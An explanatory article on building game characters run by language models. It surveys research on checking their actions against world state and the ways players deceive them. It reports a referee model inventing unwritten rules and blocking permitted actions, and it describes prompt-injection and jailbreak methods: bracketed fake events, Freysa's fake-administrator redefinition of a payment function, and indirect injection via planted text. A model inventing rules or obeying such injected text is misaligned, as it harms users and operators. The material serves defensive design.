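The constraint can even make a model less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was well-formed whether the prompt merely asked for the right format or software enforced it, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48%. Almost all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. On a different set of tasks, another small model became more accurate under the constraint, so the effect depends on the model. Ray tested nothing larger than 3 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the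 leading models. They are more relevant to characters that run on small models, like the teammate in *PUBG*.

Constrained decoding also doesn't enforce limits that the designer states only in prose. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) gives an example from Google Calendar. The description of one parameter gives a maximum of 250, but the formal definition has none, so the software would let a model write 300. If Marta's 20% limit appears only in the description of "sell item", the software won't enforce it either. The designer could put a minimum price in the formal definition, but each weapon needs a different minimum, and a fixed definition can't include how much gold the player currently has, so the game has to check both against the world state.

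### Which moment to check

If the prompt lists the player's gold as 150 and the player spends 100 at the next stall while the model is answering, the game has to compare the price with the 50 gold now in its record.

Even a fresh check can fail if the game checks the player's gold and then takes it in a separate step, because another purchase might go through in between. The game can prevent this by making the check part of the transfer, in a single operation that takes 120 gold only if the player has at least 120 and the sword is still in stock. Nothing else can change the player's gold or the shop's stock during that operation.

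Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared checking a condition in a separate step before a write with including the condition in the write itself. They used a business software database, with operations such as restarting a failed job or granting an employee access. To test the worst case, they made changes between the check and the write. Unsafe changes resulted from 45.5% of attempts with separate steps, the same share as with no check, and from none when the write included the condition.

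That test exaggerates the danger of checking and writing in separate steps in ordinary use. When other changes arrived at random times, checking just before writing led to unsafe results in at most 0.2% of attempts, while skipping the check led to as many as 66%. A game that rechecks the world state after the model answers would therefore avoid most unsafe results. Closing the remaining gap between the check and the write is still worthwhile in an online game, because players who discover it can time their actions to exploit it.

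A cruder method gives each record a version number that goes up with every change, and rejects any action based on an old version. In Zheng and colleagues' worst-case test, this also prevented every unsafe change, but it blocked 80% of the attempts in which the intervening change was harmless or there was nothing relevant to detect. If Marta's sign and stock shared a record, for example, she would refuse to sell the longsword because someone had just repainted the sign. The method that tested the actual conditions blocked none of these attempts. Like Marta's discount rule, though, it missed hazards that its written conditions didn't mention. The researchers introduced five, and all five got through every time.

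The game should also keep its own version numbers. When the software relied on the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, mainly because one model often wrote a different number from the one it had been given. For the same reason, Marta's function has no parameter for the player's gold, which the game can look up itself.

The game's message after rejecting an action affects what the model does next. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models in situations where repeating the action was never safe. When the software reported only that the version had changed and supplied a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models tried again in 48.2% of cases. When it identified the failed condition and gave the current value, they tried again in 1.6%. For Marta, "The lowest price is 96 and the player has 80" is a much more useful message than "Sale failed."

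Huang and colleagues avoid competing changes by having a single program make all the changes for a turn. This suits a game with one player who waits for each answer. In a shared world where many characters act at once, every sale would have to wait in the same queue.

### Actions that no rule foresees

Players who can type anything will try actions the game has no function for, such as throwing sand in a guard's eyes. One option is to translate the attempt into the nearest action the game does have. *Bounded Autonomy* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live multiplayer game whose characters run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and can perform 378 fixed behaviours. Software compares the character's intended action with the names of these behaviours and picks the one closest in meaning. If even the best match is poor, the character performs a safe default action instead. For example, "Teleport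 to a different dimension" was closest to "Jump", but the match was so weak that the game used the default.

Matching a character's intention to an existing behaviour ensures that the game can carry out the action, but not that the action makes sense. For example, the intention "Take a photo with them" matched a behaviour for photographing the other character naked. Guo and colleagues wrote 100 test intentions, and a human judge decided whether each match was reasonable. The judge accepted 87% of the matches for talking to another character, 84% for solitary actions and 63% for wordless actions such as gestures. Removing the 20 most explicit behaviours lowered the figure for wordless actions to 53%. Some of those behaviours had been reasonable matches for intentions like pushing somebody away, and the next closest options were often intimate gestures as well.

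A game can also use a second language model as a referee. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) does this in a fantasy game modelled on *Dungeons & Dragons*. Players describe what they want to do in their own words. A model called the Judge receives the description, the room and the state of the game, answers a set of questions about them, and either accepts the action or rejects it with a reason. Another model, the game master, then narrates the accepted action.

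Nine experienced players tried the system and filled in a questionnaire. All of them had at least one action rejected, and six thought the rejections were mostly legitimate. Six found the checks useful for immersion, but six also found them easy or fairly easy to get around, which matters once players try to persuade the referee. These are only rough impressions, because just nine players took part and the models, such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024.

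The Judge's mistakes are more informative than the questionnaire. It blocked a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost on the grounds that ghosts aren't physical, a strange ruling for a fantasy game that had no such rule. It also stopped a female character from exploring alone because she was a girl, but allowed a male character to do so. The Judge's rule wasn't written down anywhere, so a designer couldn't find and delete it, as they could with an equally bad rule in a programmer's code.

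Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VirtualCrime*, give their referee more structure. Their simulation tests how models behave when told to commit crimes such as theft or kidnapping, so it is a safety experiment rather than a game for the public, but a game could use the same kind of referee. The Judge receives the complete world state and the criminal's proposed action. It then checks whether:

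- the people, places and objects exist
- time, distance and weather permit the action
- the method is concrete and realistic
- the action fits what has happened so far
- it would break a rule or set off security
- the criminal has the necessary skill
- the criminal has any contacts the plan depends on
- the ruling follows from the world state rather than from bias or the criminal's own claims

The last check is the most useful for a game with persuasive players. If a thief says she has a master key, the Judge should look for the key in the record, and the lock should stay shut if the key isn't there.

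An impossible action always fails. For anything else, the Judge lists up to four outcomes with probabilities, and software picks one at random. When a criminal tried to smuggle out a kidnapped executive among the cleaning waste, the Judge gave a 50% chance of complete success, 30% of success with a complication, 15% of partial success and 5% of failure. The software picked success with a complication, which was a scratched door frame. A third model, the World Manager, then updated the world state, and ordinary code checked the update. That code stops people from jumping between unconnected places, keeps important objects from vanishing, and removes things that don't exist.

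Two people read 25 complete runs and rated about 200 important turns. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the Judge an average of 4.30 and the World Manager 4.57. The rulings therefore usually seemed plausible to a reader, but the researchers didn't separately measure how often a false claim fooled the Judge.

Tang and colleagues also compared four models in the role of Judge. The results largely matched on which criminals performed best but differed on how often they succeeded. The criminal played by Qwen3-Max avoided failure on 59% to 83% of its turns, depending on the Judge. Some of that gap may arise because the Judges didn't all cover the same tasks. Still, a studio that replaces its Judge with a newer model could make the game easier or harder without changing any rules.

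## How players persuade and deceive characters

Marta's lowest price for the longsword is 96 gold, and the player still has only 80. The player can try three things. The first is to argue that bandits are on the road and that a well-armed friend would help protect the smithy. The second is to lie about the world, for example by saying "I gave your apprentice the other 40 this morning" when the apprentice has received nothing. The third is to lie about the rules behind the character, by claiming that the game's makers have abolished the minimum price or that "sell item" now only reserves a sword without handing it over.

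### Which lies a designer might want

Letting players argue and bargain is a large part of the reason for giving a merchant a language model. Lies about the game world can be welcome too, because many players enjoy being a spy or a con artist. In *Where Winds Meet*, a martial-arts game set in tenth-century China, a hint above the chat window even tells players to pose as the superior of the self-satisfied officer Li Laizuo and make him accept an order he dislikes. *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners*, an unofficial guide from AllThings.How, explains that this is how to befriend him.

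A player who lies about the rules is talking to the software rather than the character. For example, the player might redefine a function called "sell item", which a medieval smith would never have heard of. Hardly any designer wants such lies to work, except in a contest built around them.

The model can't reliably tell these three things apart. Marta's persona, her rules, the stock list and the player's latest sentence all reach the model as a single text. Labels mark which parts come from the game's makers and which from the player, and developers train models to give the makers' parts priority. This training makes a model more likely to respect the labels, but the player's words can still affect how it interprets the rules.

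Prompt injection is text from a player or another source that the model treats as an instruction from the game's makers. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in material the model is likely to read later. In a shared game, a player could write an instruction in a letter and leave it on Marta's counter. If the game describes the counter in her prompt, the model would read the instruction during her conversation with the next customer.

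Even perfect labels wouldn't show whether a claim is true, because an honest customer and a liar can both say "I gave your apprentice 40 gold."

Some tactics are also hard to classify as persuasion or deception. Berlaimont and colleagues tested their referee model against eleven kinds of persuasion, including begging, flattery, humour and added context. In their example of added context, the player's character opens a locked door because he is an experienced thief who knows a trick for simple locks. This is a good argument if the character really is a thief, but otherwise it is a lie. In their example of humour, a character stretches an arm like a cartoon hero to reach a distant chest, and the player adds that the game master found this so funny that he allowed it, although the referee never made that ruling.

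### False events in *Where Winds Meet*

Everstone Studio developed *Where Winds Meet*, and the Chinese company NetEase publishes it. The free game came out worldwide on PC and PlayStation 5 on 14 November 2025. Most of its characters speak written lines, but some open a chat box where the player can type or say anything. Each of these chats has a goal, such as cheering up a lonely guard. A player who reaches the goal gains the character's friendship and occasional gifts.

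Within two weeks, players had found two ways to get the rewards without doing what the characters asked. The first was to write events in brackets, copying how the characters describe their gestures and expressions. Notebookcheck's *Players learn how to outwit every NPC in Where Winds Meet* gives the example of Lie Buxi, who is desperately looking for her two brothers. A player wrote in brackets that the brothers had appeared. Lie Buxi thanked the player, and the quest was complete. The same trick then worked with her father. Players have also used similar stage directions to persuade lords in AI Influence, a mod for *Bannerlord*.

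The other trick was to repeat the character's last few words as a question. Players call it the "Solid Snake method" after the hero of the *Metal Gear Solid* games, who often talks like this. If a character asked for help finding a treasure chest, the player asked "The treasure chest?" and kept repeating the character's words this way. According to PCGamesN, the character eventually thanked the player and ended the conversation.

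Players deceived some characters without either trick. One player told the lonely guard, Zhao Dali, that the player's character was pregnant with his child, and later that the child had died. He believed both claims, according to PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. The same player reported rising several friendship ranks with him, according to AllThings.How's *Where Winds Meet’s AI NPCs Are Already Being Pushed*. That article also describes a player who promised food to a hungry family, never handed any over, and still gained reputation.

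The bracket trick sometimes failed, particularly when players used it to claim that they had solved a riddle. Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Where Winds Meet Players Are Using the ‘Solid Snake Method’* reports that some players tried it only after the characters had given them wrong or impossible clues. One riddle about a horned animal had "elephant" as its answer.

Little was at stake, since the chats are optional and a befriended character sends only small gifts by in-game mail each week. Zhao Dali's gift raises the player's Musicality by one point, and Li Laizuo's raises Intelligence by one. But GamingBolt's *What’s the Deal With Where Winds Meet’s NPC Chatbots?* (2025) describes a character, Fu Lubao, who demands a treasure and attacks a player who insults him and refuses to give it up.

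The published explanations of why the tricks work are guesses, and they contradict each other. Spilled's *Players use Metal Gear Solid dialogue trick to farm rewards* states that the language model alone decides when to give a reward, but doesn't name a source. AllThings.How's guide says the game secretly checks for a particular outcome, such as Zhao Dali believing he could find a wife. Its other article suggests that the game measures how long and intense a conversation is. Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) reports that some players think the model is less sophisticated than ChatGPT.

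The bracket trick would work whether the model decides alone or there is a hidden check, because either would find a sentence in the conversation saying that the brothers are back. Repetition is harder to explain if the game looks for a specific outcome, because the player never supplies one. Perhaps the model has to supply everything new in the conversation and eventually writes the happy ending itself, but this is also a guess. A stronger model might be less likely to accept brothers who appear out of nowhere, but it still couldn't know where they were unless the game provided that information.

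The makers of Where Winds Meet said little. Their open letter of 23 November 2025, *Hearts Unite as the Winds Meet*, lists improvements to network connections, translations and menus but doesn't mention the AI characters. It appeared two days before Notebookcheck's report, so the studio may not yet have known about the tricks. *How NetEase Built an Authentic Wuxia Open World in Where Winds Meet*, a later interview in 80 Level, doesn't mention the characters either. Some players had the impression that the characters kept more closely to their subjects after the first few days, with boatmen who would talk only about boats. The studio may have tightened the prompts, but nobody at Everstone has confirmed any change.

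### Looking up the claim

A game can prevent this kind of cheating by checking the world state before it gives a reward. Suppose Marta offers 30 gold for ten lumps of iron ore. When the player says the ore is on the counter, the model calls a "complete quest" function. Ordinary code checks that the quest is open and that the player has ten lumps, then takes the ore and pays the gold in a single operation. If the player has no ore, the function returns that fact to the model, and Marta can ask where the ore is.

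The journalist Kicevski (2025) suggested in *Where Winds Meet players are literally confusing AI NPCs into giving rewards* that the studio, Everstone, might add inventory checks and quest flags, which are entries in the world state that record whether something has happened. Everstone had announced no such plan.

The right record depends on the claim:

| The player's claim | What the game checks |
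|---|---|
| "I've brought your ore." | The player's inventory |
| "Your brothers are home." | A quest flag that the game sets when both brothers arrive |
| "I've paid your apprentice." | The record of payments |
| "I solved your riddle." | The answer the player typed, compared with a stored answer |
| "I'm the captain of the guard." | The player's rank |
| "You'll find a wife one day." | Nothing: the conversation itself is the task |

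The last case has no simple solution, because no record shows whether a player has given Zhao Dali hope. Lie Buxi's quest may have the same problem. Spilled describes these encounters as games of conversation, so Lie Buxi's brothers may not exist outside the chat. To check for them, Everstone would first have to build a quest in which a player can find them, which takes the kind of work that chat characters are supposed to save.

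When a task consists only of conversation, the designer can limit the reward. In *Where Winds Meet*, a gift worth one point of Musicality does little damage even if the player earned it with a ridiculous story, though the studio may not have kept its rewards small for this reason.

A game that checks players' claims can still let them deceive characters if it stores what each character believes separately from what is true. If a player successfully bluffed the officer Li Laizuo, the game would record that he believes the player is his superior, and this belief could make him obey the player's orders. The player's own record would still show no rank, so an armoury that opens only for officers would stay locked.

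The same separation helps with memory. If a conversation summary includes "the player brought the brothers home", the model may treat this as a fact in every later prompt. "The player claims to have brought the brothers home" is safer. The summary should likewise record a promise of food as a promise, and the family need not show gratitude until the food arrives.

### The Freysa game

In November 2024, players of an online contest called Freysa competed to win real money from a chatbot. The chatbot controlled a pool of the cryptocurrency ether and could call a function to send all of it to a player, but its prompt told it never to do so. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) quotes the rule, under which the chatbot would fail if it decided to send the money, whatever anyone told it, and which could not change "under any circumstances".

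The programmer Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, points out that the prompt and source code were public, so players could study exactly what they were attacking. Each message cost money, and 70% of the fees went into the prize pool. The first message cost $10 and the price rose by 0.78% with each one, so the price of message n in dollars was:

price(n) = 10 × 1.0078^(n−1)

The 482nd message cost about $420 by this formula. Willison gives the final price as $444.36, and the difference may come from changes in the value of ether. The price never reached the $4,500 maximum the rules allowed, although The Decoder reports that it did.

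In total, 195 players sent 482 messages. One player posed as a security auditor and another argued that paying out would create trust between humans and AI, but both failed.

The winner, who used the name p0pular.eth, pretended to be an administrator and told the chatbot not to show security warnings. In the same message, the player told it that the function "approveTransfer" was for receiving money. The player then offered to donate $100. The model called "approveTransfer", apparently to accept the donation, and the function sent the player the entire pool of 13.19 ether, worth $47,316.05.

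The rule against sending money failed because the winner never asked the model to send any. Under the new definition, the model was accepting a donation, which the rule didn't forbid. The code behind "approveTransfer" hadn't changed, but the model had only a text description of what the function did, and the player could add text that described it differently. The sentence saying that the rule could never change gave no extra protection, because it was part of the same prompt.

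The organisers deliberately let the model decide whether to release the money. Code that blocked every payment would have kept the money safe, but it would also have made the game impossible to win. A designer might similarly build a vault in the hope that a clever player will talk the guard into opening it.

A merchant needs more protection than that. Suppose Marta has a function called "accept payment" whose code can only move gold from the player to her. A player can tell the model that the function gives gold to the player, but calling it will never take gold from her. If the player announces a gift of 100 gold and sends nothing, the call fails because the gold isn't there.

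Freysa's organisers ran two more rounds, and players won both. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives the prizes as $12,920.08 and $20,843.04, and reports that the second round ended similarly to the first. So the first win wasn't just luck, although the models of 2024 were easier to fool than those of 2026.

### Secrets and unwanted talk

A player can also do damage by making a character say something it shouldn't. Checks on function calls don't prevent this because the character doesn't have to call any function.

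In *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets*, Shiomi, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a player could get a character to reveal a secret. The character was John, a nobleman in a medieval town who had once belonged to the secret Shadow Council. His prompt included this fact and an instruction never to reveal it to the protagonist. The researchers wrote 30 lines for the protagonist to say. Some asked about the Council directly, some tried to win John's trust, and some told him to ignore his orders. The researchers started a new conversation with each line and judged from John's replies whether he had revealed the secret.

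They counted three leaks in 30 attempts. In one reply, John says that he seeks the Council's knowledge. In another he is astonished that the protagonist belonged to it, and in the third he mentions rumours about its reach. He never says that he was a member, so a stricter judge might have counted no leaks. But a player who had never heard of the Council would still learn that it exists.

The model was also small, with 3.8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how a leading model would do. But the test gave each attacker only one line, and real players can keep trying. According to AllThings.How's guide, *Where Winds Meet* has a button that restarts a chat and clears the character's memory of it. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

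The safest way to protect a secret is to leave it out of the prompt, because John can't reveal a name that the model has never received. The game could add the secret once the player has found a certain letter or reached a certain chapter, and until then tell the model only that John is nervous about his past. This doesn't suit every story, because a suspect in a murder mystery may need to know what he is hiding to lie about it well.

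Players can also get a character to say things its makers find unacceptable. In August 2026 the Japanese company SpiralAI warned players of RyzaChat, a phone game in which they chat with Ryza, the heroine of the *Atelier Ryza* games. *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* (Zotomayor, 2026) reports that SpiralAI had confirmed cases of prompt injection, in which players wrote messages that made Ryza give responses the game would normally block, including explicit, harmful and out-of-character ones.

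SpiralAI pointed to its terms of service, which forbid players to get around technical restrictions or use the generated messages for obscene purposes. It asked players to stop and said it planned to work with the authorities on serious cases. The warning also covered people who had extracted images and voice clips from the game's files. The report doesn't say how many players were involved or whether SpiralAI changed the software. Terms of service may discourage some players, but the company can enforce them only after the character has said the words.

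### Keeping player text away from privileged actions

The Decoder wrote in 2024 that no reliable defence against prompt injection existed. That is still true of defences meant to make a model immune to misleading text. A game can instead ensure that the player's text never determines which privileged actions are available. Privileged actions are those that would do real harm if misused, such as paying a reward, changing a price or opening a vault.

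In such a game, code uses the world state to choose which functions Marta can call before the model reads the player's message. "Pay reward" appears on the list only if the quest flag shows that the player has finished the quest. "Change minimum price" never appears, because no customer should be able to trigger it. The game takes the player's identity from the login, so claiming to be an administrator doesn't change the list. If the model calls a function outside the list, the game rejects the call.

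One team in the 2025 dialogue contest shortened its list of functions based on the player's last sentence. That is harmless for price lookups, but in a shop it would make the availability of a payout depend on the player's wording.

The best recent evidence on this defence comes from a simulated bank. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest, with $6,500 in prizes, in which people tried to persuade the bank's payment agent to send money to recipients it wasn't allowed to pay. The contest produced 4,371 attacks, nearly all in one week in March 2026. Uchibeke then replayed the attacks on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In one version, the bank carried out every transfer the model requested, while in the other, code first checked each transfer against a written policy.

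Three of the bank's settings allowed payments to some recipients and not others. In these settings, the models working alone made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 attempts, about one in 550. With the check, they made none in 69,297 attempts, while 25,370 payments still went through. The check refused 187 of the 25,640 transfers it examined, 148 of them because the recipient was forbidden.

The zero is unsurprising, because code that checks recipients against a list will block anyone not on it if it works properly. Uchibeke's company also makes the kind of check that the study tests. The failure rate of the models alone is more informative, and it shows that leading models now resist most of these attacks but not all. That rate may be too low, because the study replayed messages that attackers had written for one live agent, whereas a determined person could adapt to each model's answers.

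The successful attacks were also concentrated. Two of the 790 contest sessions behind these figures produced half of the forbidden payments. When Uchibeke replayed whole conversations at the least restrictive of the three settings, 111 of the 113 forbidden payments came from a single group of attempts that used forged receipts. A forged receipt works like the player's claim to have already paid Marta's apprentice. In a game, thousands of players could copy one successful message from a forum, so a character with a low average failure rate is less protected than it seems.

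The check blocks only what the policy forbids, just as Marta's price rule didn't stop her from giving the sword away. At the strictest of the three settings, the policy allowed payments to one recipient, and 809 of 1,293 attack messages led all 14 models to pay that recipient. Uchibeke doesn't count these payments as failures, since they were within the rules.

A second language model may make a poor guard because the same text can deceive it. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) gave ten cryptocurrency tasks to each of two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku. Six tasks contained indirect injections, such as a false invoice. Both models ignored the invoice but proposed sending money to a fake bridge, a supposed service for moving cryptocurrency between networks. A list of approved recipients and a guard that checked transactions with a mathematical solver each blocked the payment.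 In a scripted version of the same attack, two versions of a language-model judge allowed the payment.

That experiment had only 20 runs, and the researchers told the models they were working on a test network, which may have made the models more careful. Its main lesson for games is that a payout shouldn't depend on a referee model's opinion when the game can check a record. Referee models are still useful for judging things like whether a thief could plausibly climb a wall.

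### Is it fair to fool a character?

Many players see nothing wrong with tricking characters. Kicevski describes the reaction to the tricks in *Where Winds Meet* as mostly amused and notes that the players weren't breaking the game's code. They also gained very little. According to AllThings.How, almost any friendly conversation on the right subject eventually earns the same rewards, so the tricks mainly save time. PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts* points out that players can avoid the chat characters completely.

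This view is convincing in a single-player game. A player who cheats Marta out of a longsword affects nobody else's game, though the designer may still want to fix the trick because it makes a quest boring.

Freysa is a less obvious case because the money was real and much of it came from the losing players' fees. The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the payout as harm to property. That seems wrong, because the organisers had offered the money to anyone who could persuade the chatbot, and the other players had paid for the same chance.

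In a shared economy, tricking a character also affects other players, who haven't agreed to it. Suppose a trick gets a 120-gold longsword from Marta for free and takes two minutes. In an hour, one player can collect 30 swords, worth 3,600 gold at her normal price. If players can trade, the price of longswords will fall, and people who saved up for one will own something worth much less. The cheat can also spend the proceeds on rare goods that others then can't afford. *Where Winds Meet* had more than 9 million players within two weeks of its November release, so if one in a thousand copied a trick like this, more than 9,000 people would be using it.

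Lies can also hurt other players more directly. If a guard can attack thieves and believes whatever people say, one player can have another attacked by falsely accusing them of theft. The guard should check the game's record of crimes before attacking. He could still become suspicious of the accused player without checking, because a cold greeting does much less harm than an attack.

A designer could therefore let lies affect how a character feels about the liar, but require proof for anything the liar can sell or that affects somebody else. Punishing players for lying is harder to justify in a game that invites them to say anything. The hint for Li Laizuo tells players to deceive him, so if Everstone punished them for deceiving Lie Buxi, they would need a way to know which characters they were allowed to deceive.

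## Grudges, alliances and betrayal between characters and the player

A player who takes a longsword on credit from Marta, the smith, and never pays may come back a week later for a shield. Marta will remember the debt only if the game has stored it and puts it into her prompt, because the language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Similarly, a lord whom the player abandoned in battle can't resent it or take revenge unless somebody has built a way for him to do so.

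### What a grudge is made of

A character can hold a lasting grudge only if the game stores a memory of the event, can retrieve it later, keeps a value or label for the relationship, and lets the character request a hostile action.

The memory of a shopkeeper named Marta might include "Day 12: the player took a longsword on credit and never paid." If the game stores nothing, she greets the player as a new customer. Many games would store a summary rather than every word. PC Gamer's *Modder wires ChatGPT into Skyrim VR so NPCs can roleplay* describes an early mod that used ChatGPT to summarise each conversation when it ended. This saves space, but if the model leaves the unpaid sword out of its summary, Marta loses her grudge. In the review by Mian and colleagues, 60% of the systems had short-term memory and only 31% had long-term memory, so most of these characters probably couldn't hold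 a grudge for long.

After a few hundred conversations, Marta's memories may no longer fit in the prompt, so software has to choose which ones to include. One technique, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a store of text for passages related to the current situation and adds them to the prompt. Mian and colleagues found it in 14% of the systems. If the search uses only the player's latest words, "Good morning" may not bring up the theft, because the greeting has nothing to do with swords. Marta is then friendly until somebody mentions a longsword. For grudges, it is safer to look up memories by who is speaking and always include the serious ones.

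The relationship value is usually a number, for example from −100 to 100, but a label such as "enemy" also works. Ordinary code can read it and raise Marta's prices or close her shop without interpreting prose. Without a stored value, the model has to decide each time how much an old theft matters, so Marta might be furious in the morning and forgiving in the afternoon. If the game stores the value but no memory of the theft, the prompt doesn't explain why Marta is hostile, and the model is likely to make up a reason.

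Finally, Marta needs a function that lets her do something about the theft, such as refusing a sale or calling the guard. Without one, she may keep complaining about the theft while still selling to the thief. Gamepressure's *Villagers Beg for Mercy in Bannerlord Thanks to AI* describes an early mod in which villagers react to the player's past raids and beg for their lives, which may make the player feel guilty but doesn't stop a raid.

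### A feud without a language model

Grudges, alliances and betrayal do not require a language model. *Mount & Blade II: Bannerlord* is a war game in which the player leads a medieval clan and can serve a kingdom or rule one. On 11 November 2026 its developers released version 1.5.7, which includes a system called Blood Feud. Game Rack's *【M&B2 Bannerlord】性格特性の効果一覧と新システム「Blood Feud」* (2026) explains the rules from the official patch notes.

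If the player executes a member of another clan, that clan may start a feud. A clan run by the game can also start one by executing a member of the player's clan if relations are bad enough, and the captor's mercy trait affects the decision. Once a feud starts, the enemy clan executes the player's character whenever it gets the chance. If it captures another member of the player's clan, the chance of execution rises each day until it is certain on the tenth. When a member of the player's own clan captures an enemy, there is a 50% chance that they execute the prisoner. Neither side can offer a ransom, and the player can no longer arrange safe passage with the enemy clan.

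The feud ends if relations between the clans climb back to 0. The player can also settle it through a ransom broker, who counts the relatives each side has executed. The player pays a small fee if their clan has lost at least as many relatives as the enemy, or compensation if it has killed more. The game then sets relations to −50. The patch notes say a clan can start a feud at "at least −50", which Game Rack takes to mean −50 or worse. If so, a clan that has just made peace is already hostile enough to start another feud.

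The game builds a grudge from four parts: a count of dead relatives, a lookup by clan, a relationship value and an execution. A player can work out the danger in advance, and a designer can find the line of code that caused it. But the player can't apologise, plead that the dead man was a traitor, or offer a marriage to end the killing, because the game has no way to assess such appeals, though a language model could.

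### What the lords in AI Influence can do

AI Influence connects language models to the characters of *Bannerlord*. Its tutorials, last updated in January 2026, cover game versions 1.3.9 to 1.3.13, so they predate Blood Feud.

A solo developer who goes by MFive made the mod. MFive told Player2 in an interview for *How a solo modder’s attempt to make conversations matter went viral* that it began as a private project, inspired by old videos in which talking to a *Bannerlord* character had technical effects in the game. MFive tested the diplomacy alone, then released an unfinished version so that players could help find bugs. Player2 sells access to language models and has an interest in the mod's success, but its account of the testing is plausible and not especially flattering.

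Players can run the characters with Player2, a paid model from a company such as DeepSeek, or a smaller model on their own computer. The same lord can therefore behave very differently for two players in the same situation.

The tutorials list the actions that a character can request:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Movement and war | Follow the player, travel to a town, patrol, attack a party, besiege a castle, raid a village |
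| Confrontation with the player | Attack, surrender, accept the player's surrender, let the player go |
| Money | Transfer money to or from the player, sell the player a workshop |
| Marriage | Propose, accept or reject |
| Allegiance | Join the player's clan or kingdom, hire the player as a mercenary, offer to make the player a vassal |
| Diplomacy | Declare war, make peace, form or break an alliance, agree on trade, demand territory, tribute or reparations |

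A character can also carry out several movements in order. For example, the player might ask a companion to visit two towns, attack some bandits and come back.

A lord betrays the player by using an ordinary action from the list, such as "attack" or "break alliance", when the player is counting on him. The list has no separate "betray" action, so the designer can't prevent betrayal by removing one function. Removing "attack" would also make every enemy lord harmless in conversation.

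The list also lacks an action for a vassal to leave the player's kingdom on his own initiative. A lord can bring his clan into the kingdom through conversation, but the matching action for leaving only lets him accept the player's decision to release him. A vassal who has come to hate the player may attack, and the game's ordinary rules may make his clan defect, but he can't tell the player he is leaving and then do it.

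MFive's *AI Influence Update 3.0.0* adds orders, recruitment and vassalage through dialogue, as well as full battles inside towns that start from a conversation. If a conversation turns hostile, the character can attack the player immediately. The game then brings in guards, and civilians panic, flee or join the fight. Afterwards the town loses some prosperity every day for a set period. The mod saves this penalty in a file, so it continues after the player quits and returns, even if the model no longer has a record of who insulted whom.

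### When an agreement counts

According to the tutorials, a character should use the money action only when it agrees to transfer money, not while it is making or refusing an offer. Similarly, the sale of a workshop must wait for a final agreement on the price.

The condition is necessary because people mention sums of money long before they hand any over. Suppose the player asks a lord for 1,000 denars, the game's currency, and the lord replies, "I might lend you a thousand if you clear the bandits from my road." If the model requests the transfer at this point, the player gets the money and has no reason to clear the bandits. The transfer is right when the player returns and the lord says, "Well done, here is your thousand." Both replies include the sum, the lender and the borrower, so they can be told apart only by their meaning.

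Ordinary code would struggle to check whether the two sides have agreed, because the agreement exists only in the conversation. It could easily check whether the lord has 1,000 denars, but the tutorials don't explain whether the mod does this. They also don't explain whether the condition about agreement is more than an instruction to the model. Most likely, the model judges whether the two sides have agreed and code then moves the money, but this is an inference.

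Players can also influence the judgement. The tutorials recommend writing actions between asterisks to make characters easier to persuade, which is similar to the bracket trick in *Where Winds Meet*. In one example, the player tells a doubtful king to ask his advisers, then writes that the advisers agree the player is telling the truth. The tutorials present this as a way to correct the model's misunderstandings, and it probably does help when a lord wrongly disbelieves an honest player. But it works just as well for a liar, and a lord who later learns that he trusted false advisers has good reason to feel betrayed.

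### From a conversation to a war

AI Influence gives each campaign its own folder, with a file for each character. The file contains the character's personality, their conversations with the player, the secrets they know and the recent events they have heard about.

If the player tells a lord of the kingdom of Battania that the rival Khuzaits have poisoned a well, the mod saves the exchange in the lord's file. A model later reads the new parts of the conversation and may turn them into what the mod calls a dynamic event, which can be a rumour, a piece of news or a political crisis. Each event has a type, an importance from 1 to 10, a list of the kingdoms involved, a spreading speed, an expiry date and a setting that determines whether rulers may respond to it.

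The event then reaches other characters, and the mod adds it to their files. If rulers are allowed to respond, a model writes a public statement for a ruler and attaches an action, which may be to do nothing, propose peace or declare war. The statement's entry lists the target kingdom, the reason and the event that provoked it. The mod carries out the action and changes the relations between the kingdoms. The same process can also form or break an alliance.

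A player who rules a kingdom can make public statements too, through a governor. According to the tutorials, other rulers evaluate these statements rather than automatically accept them, so a peace offer from a king who has repeatedly broken promises may fail.

The tutorials don't describe any step that checks a rumour against the game's own record, so the well may not need to exist. A false rumour could also do damage without a war. MFive's update lets dynamic events change a settlement's prosperity, food, security and loyalty every day for a set time, so a lie told to one lord might leave a distant town short of food.

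Several limits keep this from spreading everywhere. A model fully controls only the characters the player has spoken to, and the others know nothing of recent events until the player first talks to them. The tutorials recommend limiting such characters to about 100, since more can slow or freeze the game. The mod also removes expired events from the characters' files. As a result, a lord who heard about the poisoned well only as a rumour will eventually lose that information, while the lord who heard about it from the player still has a record of the conversation.

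Characters don't share their conversations with each other by default, so a player who cheats one lord can still find his brother friendly, unless the mod has turned the cheating into a game event. The ChatSync add-on copies conversations between characters the player selects. This suits a council of advisers, but it can also lead them all to hold the same grudge.

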